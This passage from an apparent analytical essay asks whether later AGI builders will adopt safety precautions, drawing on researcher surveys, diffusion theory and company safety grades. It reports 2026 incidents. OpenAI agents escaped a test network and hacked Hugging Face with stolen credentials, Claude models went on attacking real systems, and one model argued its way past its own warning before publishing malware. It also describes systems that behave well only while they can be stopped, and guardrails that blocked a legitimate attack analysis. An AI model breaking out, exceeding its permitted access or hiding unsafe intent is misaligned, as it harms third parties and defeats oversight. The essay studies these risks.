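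A larger sample suggests otherwise. In its *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, AI Impacts reports that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. If ignorance were the main cause of dismissal, their estimate should have been lower. Grace and colleagues report that people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, but again, this could be because worried people think about the subject more.

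A better test is to give people the argument and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages: Russell on alignment, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been chance, and no passage had a reliably different effect from the others. The last part of the survey reached 87 people, or about 22 per passage, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

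A public event at Harvard University had a much clearer effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

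This supports the knowledge explanation for newcomers, though only modestly, and counts against it for everyone else. The newcomers had chosen to attend, and the audience as a whole started from a median ten times that of the researchers in the 2023 survey. The newcomers gave their second answers straight after the event, so the change may not have lasted. They also weren't people with a system to build and a reason to hope that the argument was wrong.

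If lack of knowledge is the main cause, dismissal should be most common among later builders who are new to the field, such as hobbyists and small firms, and fairly easy to correct. But the two tests suggest that arguments work best on people who have no view yet, and an engineer able to retrain an AGI will probably already have one.

### Considered disagreement

Some people know the argument well and reject it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a detailed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment as separate problems. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

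Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technology helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, not when somebody develops it. Before a new ability in the laboratory affects society, companies have to design products, users have to learn, and organisations and laws have to change. These steps slow the effects down and give people a chance to shape them. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also come from what people and institutions allow it to do, so it can't escape them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that people can keep AI under control without aligning it, and that this doesn't look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They regard superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

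Much depends on whether outside limits would hold against a system more capable than the people who enforce them. With later builders, it is also unclear whether anyone would impose limits at all. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of overlapping safeguards is medicine, where malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. A hobbyist with a downloaded AGI faces nothing comparable, and an intelligence agency can exempt itself. For such cases, their approach relies on resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover. But a later essay making a similar argument, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. The argument is therefore much less reassuring about hobbyists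 and intelligence agencies, the builders who matter most here, than about hospitals.

Calling the position itself misalignment dismissal would be unfair, because a small firm that followed it faithfully would restrict what its AGI could reach, monitor it and keep people in charge of important decisions. These controls would all help against a misaligned system. The firm might well skip testing what the system was trying to do, because it would not expect the answer to matter much. It would be worse if a builder took reassurance from the title and left out the controls.

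Rejecting the position does not guarantee caution either. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. But it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right anyway. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must keep control of AI's direction and not slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up. An armed force could easily adopt that reasoning.

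Disagreement of this kind also responds slowly to evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves. But they say a new breakthrough shouldn't make anybody doubt their view, because it concerns how slowly AI's abilities produce effects. They also describe both their view and the belief in imminent superintelligence as worldviews, in which assumptions, vocabulary and readings of the evidence reinforce one another. That would explain why Field's reading passages had so little effect.

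Other people reject one part of the argument and keep the rest. Nielsen (2025) writes in *ASI existential risk* that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so mistakenly dismiss existential risk as a whole. Nielsen thinks the deeper danger is the destructive power that such a system would give to anyone. In the London survey, nearly a quarter of answers named malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Later builders with the same concerns might be cautious only about misuse.

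If developers dismiss misalignment risk mainly because they have examined the case for it and disagree, dismissal will persist among well-informed later builders, because they will have respectable arguments to cite. That would last at least until a system breaks through controls its owner trusted.

### Incentives and group identity

Nielsen attributes the disagreement over AI risk mainly to sincere differences in assumptions. People also have reasons to want the risk to be unreal, but he thinks it is too glib to explain the disagreement that way. He points out that many prominent people who worry about AI have given up fortunes to work on safety, and that sceptics have far more interest in staying alive than in getting richer.

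That answers the charge of cynicism but not of wishful thinking, since wishful thinkers believe what they say. A founder whose company would fail if it delayed a release has a strong incentive to believe reassuring arguments. The desire to stay alive is also a weak restraint when there are many builders. If one builder holds back while forty-nine go ahead, it loses the profit and removes very little of the danger.

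Surveys show only a small difference in how dismissive company and university researchers are. If money shaped belief strongly, company researchers should be much more dismissive. In the London survey, about the same share of each group named existential risk, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by Karanam, who sorted most of the answers. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% in both industry and academia. O'Donovan and colleagues, however, found researchers in firms more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale, but the industry averages are consistent with a group of only about 14 people. The same group disagreed more strongly than academics or safety researchers with the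 claim that safety work wastes time.

However, employees are an imperfect test because a salaried engineer has less at stake in a release than a founder or investor, and none of these surveys reports founders' views separately.

Group identity is harder to measure. Field writes that the online argument has turned tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. People who wanted AGI soon agreed on average that we can always turn a bad system off (3.4 out of 5), while those who never wanted it built disagreed (1.8). This may reflect loyalty to a camp, but people may instead have judged the danger first and chosen their preferred timetable accordingly. A survey by Grace and colleagues gives a stronger hint. About 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due to a large extent or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers who think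 that will discount warnings from outside their field, regardless of the warnings' content.

On this explanation, dismissal among later builders would depend on what each of them stands to lose. A start-up that has to release its AGI within months would be more dismissive than an established company with a reputation to protect, and the start-up's opinions would change after customers, insurers or regulators changed its incentives. Warnings from rivals could make builders more dismissive. An open-weight community that thinks the large laboratories are trying to shut it out would see their warnings about misalignment as an excuse to do so.

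The three explanations probably apply to different people. Lack of knowledge fits newcomers best, and settled disagreement fits trained researchers. Incentives have little visible effect on what employees say they believe, though they may influence what a company does much more.

### Do the people surveyed resemble later builders?

These researchers are a narrower group than the people who might build a cheap AGI. In the London survey, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, a quarter worked in the United States and 8% in China, and everyone answered in English. The two large surveys date from 2023 and 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. None of the surveys reports results for small firms or open-weight developers, and they could provide little evidence about spies or gangs. The surveys also include worried people who would choose not to build an AGI.

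AI Impacts found that survey respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. This group was also less likely to respond to the survey. Their answers give no reason to expect more dismissal from builders trained in Asia, although where people studied is weak evidence about the company or ministry they later work for.

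Anyone who sets out to build an AGI presumably believes it can be built. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Later builders may therefore be more aware of the danger than the average researcher, but also more eager to move quickly.

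Some of today's reasons for dismissal will also stop applying. Nobody who is retraining an AGI can say that AGI is too far away to worry about, as 42% of Field's respondents did, or that current methods will never produce it. But later builders could easily still believe that AI systems are tools without goals and that people can always switch them off. They would also have a new reason for dismissal, because the first AGIs would have been running for years without a catastrophe. That record is much weaker evidence about the next system than it seems, because there can be later builders only if the earlier systems did not destroy the world.

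## By what routes could caution reach later builders, and what blocks them?

The surveys cover people who already work in AI, but most later builders have yet to start and could still pick up some caution along the way. They might learn about misalignment from published research, copy more careful developers, be frightened by an accident, or yield to pressure from a customer or regulator. Some would even take precautions unknowingly, because the model they started from already included them. But the routes that work best for companies mostly don't reach hobbyists, spies and gangs.

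### Learning from those who went first

The most obvious route is for leading laboratories to work out how to detect and reduce misalignment, and for later builders to read and use the results. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), by the sociologist Everett Rogers, gives a reason to expect this to go slowly. Rogers called a practice preventive if people have to act now to avoid something unwanted later. Such practices catch on slowly, partly because the reward comes late. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. The reward may also never come, as *Healthy Food as a New Technology* points out about diet, and people can't see the harm that successful prevention averted.

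Testing for misalignment has all of these drawbacks. Suppose a start-up spends three months checking whether its AGI behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching, and finds nothing wrong. It can't tell whether the system is safe or the test was too weak, and it has lost three months either way. If it finds and fixes a fault, nobody sees the disaster it prevented, including competitors who might have followed its example. A doctor promoting a vaccine can at least point to unvaccinated people who fell ill. Most of the benefit of testing also goes to people outside the company. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI risk, notes that a developer who cuts corners to deploy first stands to keep the gains but bears only a small fraction of the added danger.

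People do sometimes like prevention, though. In *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023) predicted that solar power's preventive quality, its help against climate change, would put Finnish electricity customers off it. In their 284 complete survey responses, this quality was instead the strongest predictor of wanting to sign up. But the respondents had chosen to answer a survey on an electricity company's website, they reported only their intentions, and the basic fee for a solar contract was about €4 a month. Prevention may appeal to people when it is cheap and they already accept the danger, which a builder who dismisses misalignment risk does not.

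Reading research also takes expertise. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned a second programming language much more effectively than students new to programming. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may shut itself out for good, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. Because it knows little, it misses the signs that the field matters and doesn't invest, and by the time it sees them, catching up costs more.

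Cohen and Levinthal also doubted that a firm can simply buy the knowledge it lacks. A specialist can follow outside research and explain it to colleagues, but they need some background of their own to use it. A small firm that hires one safety researcher may therefore get reports that nobody else there can act on. An engineer who retrains an AGI must already know a good deal about how such systems work, so lockout should be weaker for them. It seems more likely among people who follow a recipe they do not understand.

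Later builders can't read some of what is known about safety, because the leading companies no longer publish their best training methods, and safety methods are hard to separate from them. Karnofsky suggested in 2022 that careful developers share safety techniques widely but say less about what their systems can do, and he admitted that the distinction would often be unclear. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful, so its owner has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

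Published safety research is hard for an outsider to trust. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a safety paper has to show that a system won't do something even under pressure, whereas an ordinary AI paper has to show that a system can do something. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties, but none cited an outside replication, audit or test of its main claim. The sample is very small and Navaie assessed it alone, but it suggests that independent checks are uncommon. A later builder choosing between published methods would often have only the developers' word that the methods work.

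### Copying other developers

A company can also adopt a precaution without reading any of this research, because organisations in the same field tend to grow alike. The sociologist Walter Powell used to see colourfully dressed students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. He and Paul DiMaggio wondered what caused this kind of sameness, and published their answer in 1983. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of that article, distinguish three kinds of pressure:

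- coercive pressure, which comes from the state and from others on whom an organisation depends;
- mimetic pressure, which leads an organisation that is unsure what to do to copy one that looks successful;
- normative pressure, which comes from professionals who have learned the same standards and take them from one employer to the next.

A start-up might publish a safety framework (a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) because its main investor insists, because its founders see that Anthropic has one, or because its engineers came from companies where a framework was normal. Karnofsky similarly hoped that leading companies would commit not to release systems that failed certain tests, and that newer ones would feel a soft pressure to do the same, because refusing would put off employees and investors. He also hoped that regulations and treaties would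 eventually adopt the same principles.

Newcomers copy what they can see, which includes a published framework but not the meeting in which somebody used it to delay a release. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. They warn of symbolic compliance, in which an organisation carries out the rituals of risk management for their own sake. A start-up could copy every heading of a rival's framework and still have nobody with the authority to stop a launch.

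Conformity also spreads whatever the admired companies are doing, including carelessness. If the leaders cut their testing from three months to three weeks, followers will probably cut theirs too. The pressure to conform only affects builders who belong to the field. A hobbyist has no investors and no staff who might resign, and mostly wants the respect of other hobbyists. An intelligence agency may hire engineers from the big laboratories, who would bring some of those laboratories' habits. A gang working from stolen parameters has little contact with anyone who would object.

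### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a closed network during a hacking test. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes how they used an internal software store as a message board to coordinate and looked for a way onto the internet. Between 8 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might have material for solving the test, and they used stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws to reach it. No person had ordered the attack. OpenAI has attributed it to misalignment and notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected.

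Anthropic, a competitor, began to search its own records two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the machines online. Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. In August Meta confirmed a press report that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, again on machines that Irregular had misconfigured. Google has also acknowledged an incident.

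So an accident at one company can make a rival look for the same problem within two days. But all four companies are among the largest in the field, and they have records and the staff to search them. Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed anything until the review. A small firm that doesn't keep or read its logs could have the same accident and never find out.

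Later builders' caution also depends on what lesson they draw from these incidents. OpenAI called its incident misalignment, but the other three companies traced theirs to badly configured test environments. Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is reasonable given that it had told the models that nothing they encountered was real. A later builder could conclude that the model is fine and only the test environment needs to be more secure. That conclusion is harder to accept because, in all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on attacking.

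Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI blamed haste, telling the Los Angeles Times in *Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms* (2026) that companies under such intense competition were bound to cut corners. The investor Bill Gurley objected to companies talking about their models' misconduct in the third person, as if somebody else had built them. Both may well be right, but a hobbyist who isn't racing anyone could take Yoon's explanation as a reason to think the problem doesn't apply to them.

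A worse accident would probably frighten more people. But to be a useful warning, it would have to be bad enough to change minds, leave time to act, and be hard to explain away as somebody else's mistake.

### What a quiet record does to caution

OpenAI had a warning before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue.

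This looks like an example of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and breaking it gradually becomes normal. Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the case. Engineers had seen for years that hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came home anyway, NASA took it as more evidence that the erosion was tolerable. On the night before the last launch, engineers warned that the cold might make the seals fail. By then the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, instead of NASA having to prove it safe. NASA launched, and all seven astronauts died. The managers sincerely believed that the flight was safe, so Vaughan's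 explanation doesn't require anyone to have been reckless.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this kind of drift, and find all of them at today's leading AI companies:

- pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle;
- people treat past success as evidence of safety;
- the division of labour keeps warnings from those who could act on them;
- overseers grow too close to the organisations they oversee, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the American aviation regulator.

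A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. Before *Challenger*, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would still return safely 38% of the time. If a certain kind of AGI caused a disaster in 1% of deployments, there would be about a 5% chance of 300 deployments in a row without one. Even that calculation holds only if every deployment is alike, and a later builder's retrained system may differ a lot from the earlier ones. Barkett and colleagues want developers to treat earlier deployments as precedent, not proof, and to provide fresh evidence of safety for each new generation.

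The theory explains disasters better than it predicts them. Barkett and colleagues chose three failures because investigators had documented them exhaustively, and they say the cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly. Some relaxations are also right, because some precautions guard against dangers that don't exist. OpenAI's decision in June may have been a single misjudgement rather than part of a drift.

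Most of the drift toward looser rules would happen before later builders arrived. When a new technology lacks mature standards, current industry practice becomes the baseline. An early laboratory that relaxes its rules may still employ people who remember why the rules existed, but a firm founded five years later would treat the relaxed rules as normal and have no stricter ones to go back to.

The remedies don't depend on believing in misalignment. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from AI but still recommend senior safety posts, rewards for habitual critics and serious self-examination after near misses. A builder who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology could adopt all of these without giving up that view.

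### Customers who want obedient products

Customers already want some of what alignment researchers want. A firm that buys an AI agent to keep its accounts will stop paying for it if it invents entries or moves money without permission. This is the market version of the guest's argument in Yudkowsky's 2021 chat. The pressure should be especially strong on small AI builders, because they can't survive losing many customers.

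Karnofsky replies that making a system safe enough to sell may take much less work, and a different kind of work, than making it robustly safe. A system that is safe enough to sell may behave well only while people can stop it. He calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who learned what two of his daughters were like only after he gave them his power. Two accounting agents could have identical records over a year of ordinary use even if only one of them would still behave well after gaining control of the company's servers. Customers couldn't tell which agent was safer, so they couldn't choose to pay extra for it, and the seller may not be able to tell either.

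Customers also sometimes push against caution. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, it first used Anthropic's models, but their guardrails blocked the request because they treated analysing an attack like launching one. It then used a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, as BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports. Those guardrails exist to prevent misuse, not misalignment, but a customer in an emergency is unlikely to distinguish between kinds of safety feature. A later builder who wanted that customer's business would have a reason to advertise fewer of them.

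This route doesn't affect builders without customers. A hobbyist or spy agency that builds an AGI for its own use would notice if it disobeyed day to day, but nobody outside could demand more than that everyday obedience.

### Law

Governments can move fast against a large company. According to BTPM, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable from public release in June 2026 over hacking concerns, then allowed it back two weeks later after they reached an agreement. To withdraw a model that people had already downloaded, a government would first have to find every copy.

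The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model's parameters and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble includes unintended problems of control among the risks to consider.

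Developers of models below that line have much lighter duties. They must document the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data, though those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation. None of these duties requires a small developer to look for misalignment. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who retrains another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third as many calculations as the original training, which few hobbyists could afford.

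A threshold based on training calculations also covers less as algorithms improve. Suppose an AGI takes 10^26 calculations to train, and better algorithms cut that number to a third each year. After just over two years, a new builder could train an equally capable system and stay below the threshold. The Commission could still use its power to designate smaller models, but only for models it knows about.

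The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, each of which would let the government block dangerous models, but none had passed. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability can reach small firms that inspection might miss, because a victim can sue a company no regulator had heard of. It deters builders much less if they have no money or can't be identified.

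### Precautions that come with the model

Most later builders will probably start with somebody else's work and inherit some of its precautions without choosing them. A student who retrains an open-weight AGI gets whatever safety training its first developer gave it. If popular retraining software tested for deception by default, thousands of people would run the test without having thought about deceptive AI. Defaults are therefore the best way to reach builders who would not respond to an argument, and only a few publishers and toolmakers would need to cooperate.

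But only some precautions come with a model's parameters. The Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents had their normal safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its public products, which it says would have blocked the attacks. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model similarly gets the safety training but not the monitoring. In Anthropic's incidents, only one of the three models stopped after recognising that its target was real, and by then it had already broken into a company's application. Three incidents are too few to show how well safety training works alone, but they are a reason not to rely on it.

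A built-in test would also help builders notice when retraining has accidentally damaged inherited safety training, as long as they look at the result and can interpret it. But a flaw in a popular recipe would affect everyone who used it.

### Costs, and what builders do when safety gets cheaper

Free tools matter most to small builders because many safety costs do not shrink with the project. Karnofsky's extra 10% scales with the size of the training run, but designing tests, reading the results and having somebody on call might cost, say, $2 million whatever the size of the run. That would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion run and 20% to that of a $10 million run, and it would be 20 times the cost of a $100,000 run. As training gets cheaper, the last builders to arrive would therefore save the largest share of their bill by skipping this work.

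Making safety cheaper or better can backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on technology races, models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In every round, each state decides whether to wait or go ahead. If it goes ahead, it chooses between the most capable version it can build and a weaker one that it understands better. The more capable version improves its odds in the race but raises the chance of an accident that would hurt both states.

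When researchers make a given version of the technology safer, they directly reduce the danger, but a state may respond by switching to a more capable and riskier version than it would otherwise have dared to use. Over some range, the switch adds more risk than the safety work removes, so total risk rises. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the risk.

A much simpler example, with only one decision and no option to wait, shows how this can happen. Suppose a careful version has a 50% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster, while a bold version has an 80% chance of winning. The builder values winning at 10 and a disaster at -40.

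| Disaster risk of the bold version | Value of careful version | Value of bold version | Choice | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 4.0 | Careful | 1% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 6.0 | Bold | 5% |
| 0.5% | 4.6 | 7.8 | Bold | 0.5% |

Halving the danger of the bold version makes a disaster five times as likely, because the builder now chooses that version. Only the much larger improvement in the last row makes a disaster less likely than it was at the start.

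Hostility between the competitors changes the result. Suppose the rival wins whenever this builder doesn't, and the builder counts the rival's victory as a loss of 10. The builder would then choose the bold version even at a 10% risk of disaster, so every improvement in safety would reduce the danger. In their full model, Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety research is more likely to help between bitter enemies, because they are already taking the risk, although hostility itself never makes a disaster less likely. They also find that the competitor most tempted to cut corners is one that is behind but still close enough to win by doing so, since one that is far behind tends to give up.

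The result is less worrying when applied to builders who dismiss misalignment, because a builder can only respond to a lower risk if it was already weighing that risk. One that thinks the chance of disaster is zero will choose the bold version in every row of the table. Safer methods can't make it any bolder, and they help if it inherits them by default. Most small firms and hobbyists also aren't competing for a decisive victory over a single rival, unlike the two states in the model. The model is a much better fit for a government that takes misalignment seriously and is racing another government.

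### Advice from AI systems

Later builders will be able to get advice from AI assistants, which the first laboratories lacked. A hobbyist who asks an assistant to set up a retraining run might learn from the reply that the plan includes no test for deception, and get a working test as well. This could provide some of the expertise that Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm has to build up for itself, at almost no cost and when the builder needs it. It could also reach people who belong to no professional community. Karnofsky expected AI systems to help find and explain dangers.

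Whether AI assistants warn builders about misalignment depends on the companies that train them, which may not want their products to lecture paying customers. A builder who finds the warnings tiresome can switch to another assistant, much as Hugging Face switched models. And a builder who has already retrained an open-weight model may be asking that model for advice after removing part of its safety training.

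An AI assistant's advice might also be wrong in a way that suits the builder. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was preparing to publish a malicious software package. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned its way back to the view that everything around it was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An assistant that can talk itself out of a correct warning about its own actions could do the same with a warning about a builder's training run. A builder who wanted to go ahead would have little reason to object, and would struggle to spot the mistake without some expertise.

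## Have newer AI companies taken up the safety practices of the first ones?

The AI industry since 2023 provides a small natural test of those routes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic developed many of the safety practices now used for advanced models. Companies such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek entered the market later and could copy those practices or ignore them. The test involves few companies and has no control group, but it covers what companies did, whereas the surveys covered only what researchers think.

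### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting model parameters from theft and reporting what the models can and can't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 had kept these promises. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria and gave a company a point for each one that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

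The average score was 52%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 42.5%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced models, all scored at least 60% and averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other ten companies.

These are almost the same finding, because the six forum members are all the July signatories except Inflection, which scored only 37%, no better than the latecomers. It is also unclear whether the forum makes its members more careful, since its four founders were already among the most careful companies.

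Some of the September group, such as Palantir and Salesforce, mainly sell business software. The signatories most like later builders are young companies that trained their own models, and they scored poorly. Cohere got 43%, and Inflection and Stability AI got 37% each.

The practices that spread furthest also help sales. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do. But only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested for every danger on the White House's list, which included systems acting autonomously. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

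The average score for protecting model parameters was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Secrecy explains some of the low scores, because describing a defence in detail can help a thief. A few signatories also had little worth stealing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft still earned two of the three points. If the other scores reflect weak security, later builders may find unreleased systems easy to steal.

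The scores don't show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare them with companies that never signed. The promises were also vague, and the researchers gave credit for any constructive step.

### Grades from a campaigning organisation

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent comparison that includes the newcomers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

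One of the six areas, existential safety, is close to the subject of this forecast. It covers a company's plans for controlling very capable systems, its checks for misalignment when its own staff use a model, and the safety research it does or supports. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. By this measure, the newcomers have adopted very few of the safety practices, though the reviewers thought even the leaders had no credible plan for them to copy.

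The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI safety. It organised the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, and it describes its index as a way to put reputational pressure on companies. The index's indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the Institute's questionnaire. The panel includes Stuart Russell and others who have warned about AI for years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would probably have marked companies very differently on existential safety.

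A bigger problem is that the panel could only grade what companies disclose. The five companies that answered the questionnaire all ranked above the four that didn't. Secretive companies may well be careless, but the panel also had less evidence of anything they did right. The overall grade also covers much that has little to do with misalignment. For instance, xAI failed on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including children. The large gap between Anthropic and Mistral is therefore more trustworthy than the small one between Z.ai and xAI.

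### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs around the deadline, and xAI published a draft. Mistral and Z.ai had also made the promise, but in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from either.

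Newer companies can get help writing a safety framework. Campos, the founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, mentions in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), by METR, a group that tests advanced models, is a template that anyone may copy, with sample wording and gaps to fill in.

Even so, the spread of safety frameworks slowed after the Seoul deadline. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of November 2025. In June 2026, these five were still the only companies with frameworks among those the institute graded. DeepSeek became the sixth in December 2026.

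| Company | First major model | First safety framework | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | September 2023 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | December 2023 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Bard, March 2023 | May 2024 | C | D |
| Meta | Llama, February 2023 | February 2025 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | ChatGLM, March 2023 | None by June 2026 | D− | F |
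| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen, April 2023 | None by June 2026 | D− | F |
| xAI | Grok, November 2023 | February 2025 (draft) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | December 2026 | F | F |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | None by June 2026 | F | F |

The three leaders each published a safety framework between 6 and 14 months after their first major model. xAI took 15 months to produce a draft, and Meta and DeepSeek took about two years. (DeepSeek had released earlier models, but R1 was the first to attract wide attention.) xAI, Meta and DeepSeek should have been quicker than the leaders, because they had several examples to copy.

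### Publishing a framework and following it

A safety framework makes little difference unless it can delay a release, and the leading companies have been making that less likely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. xAI has risk thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions.

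A company that drops such a promise may still believe in the danger but have decided that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody less careful. Whatever the leaders' reasons, DeepSeek wrote its first policy after they had loosened theirs, as the normalisation of deviance would predict.

Companies do sometimes act on these dangers. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Newer companies took similar steps within months, as the Chinese cases below show. However, these decisions were mostly about misuse.

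### xAI, Meta and Mistral

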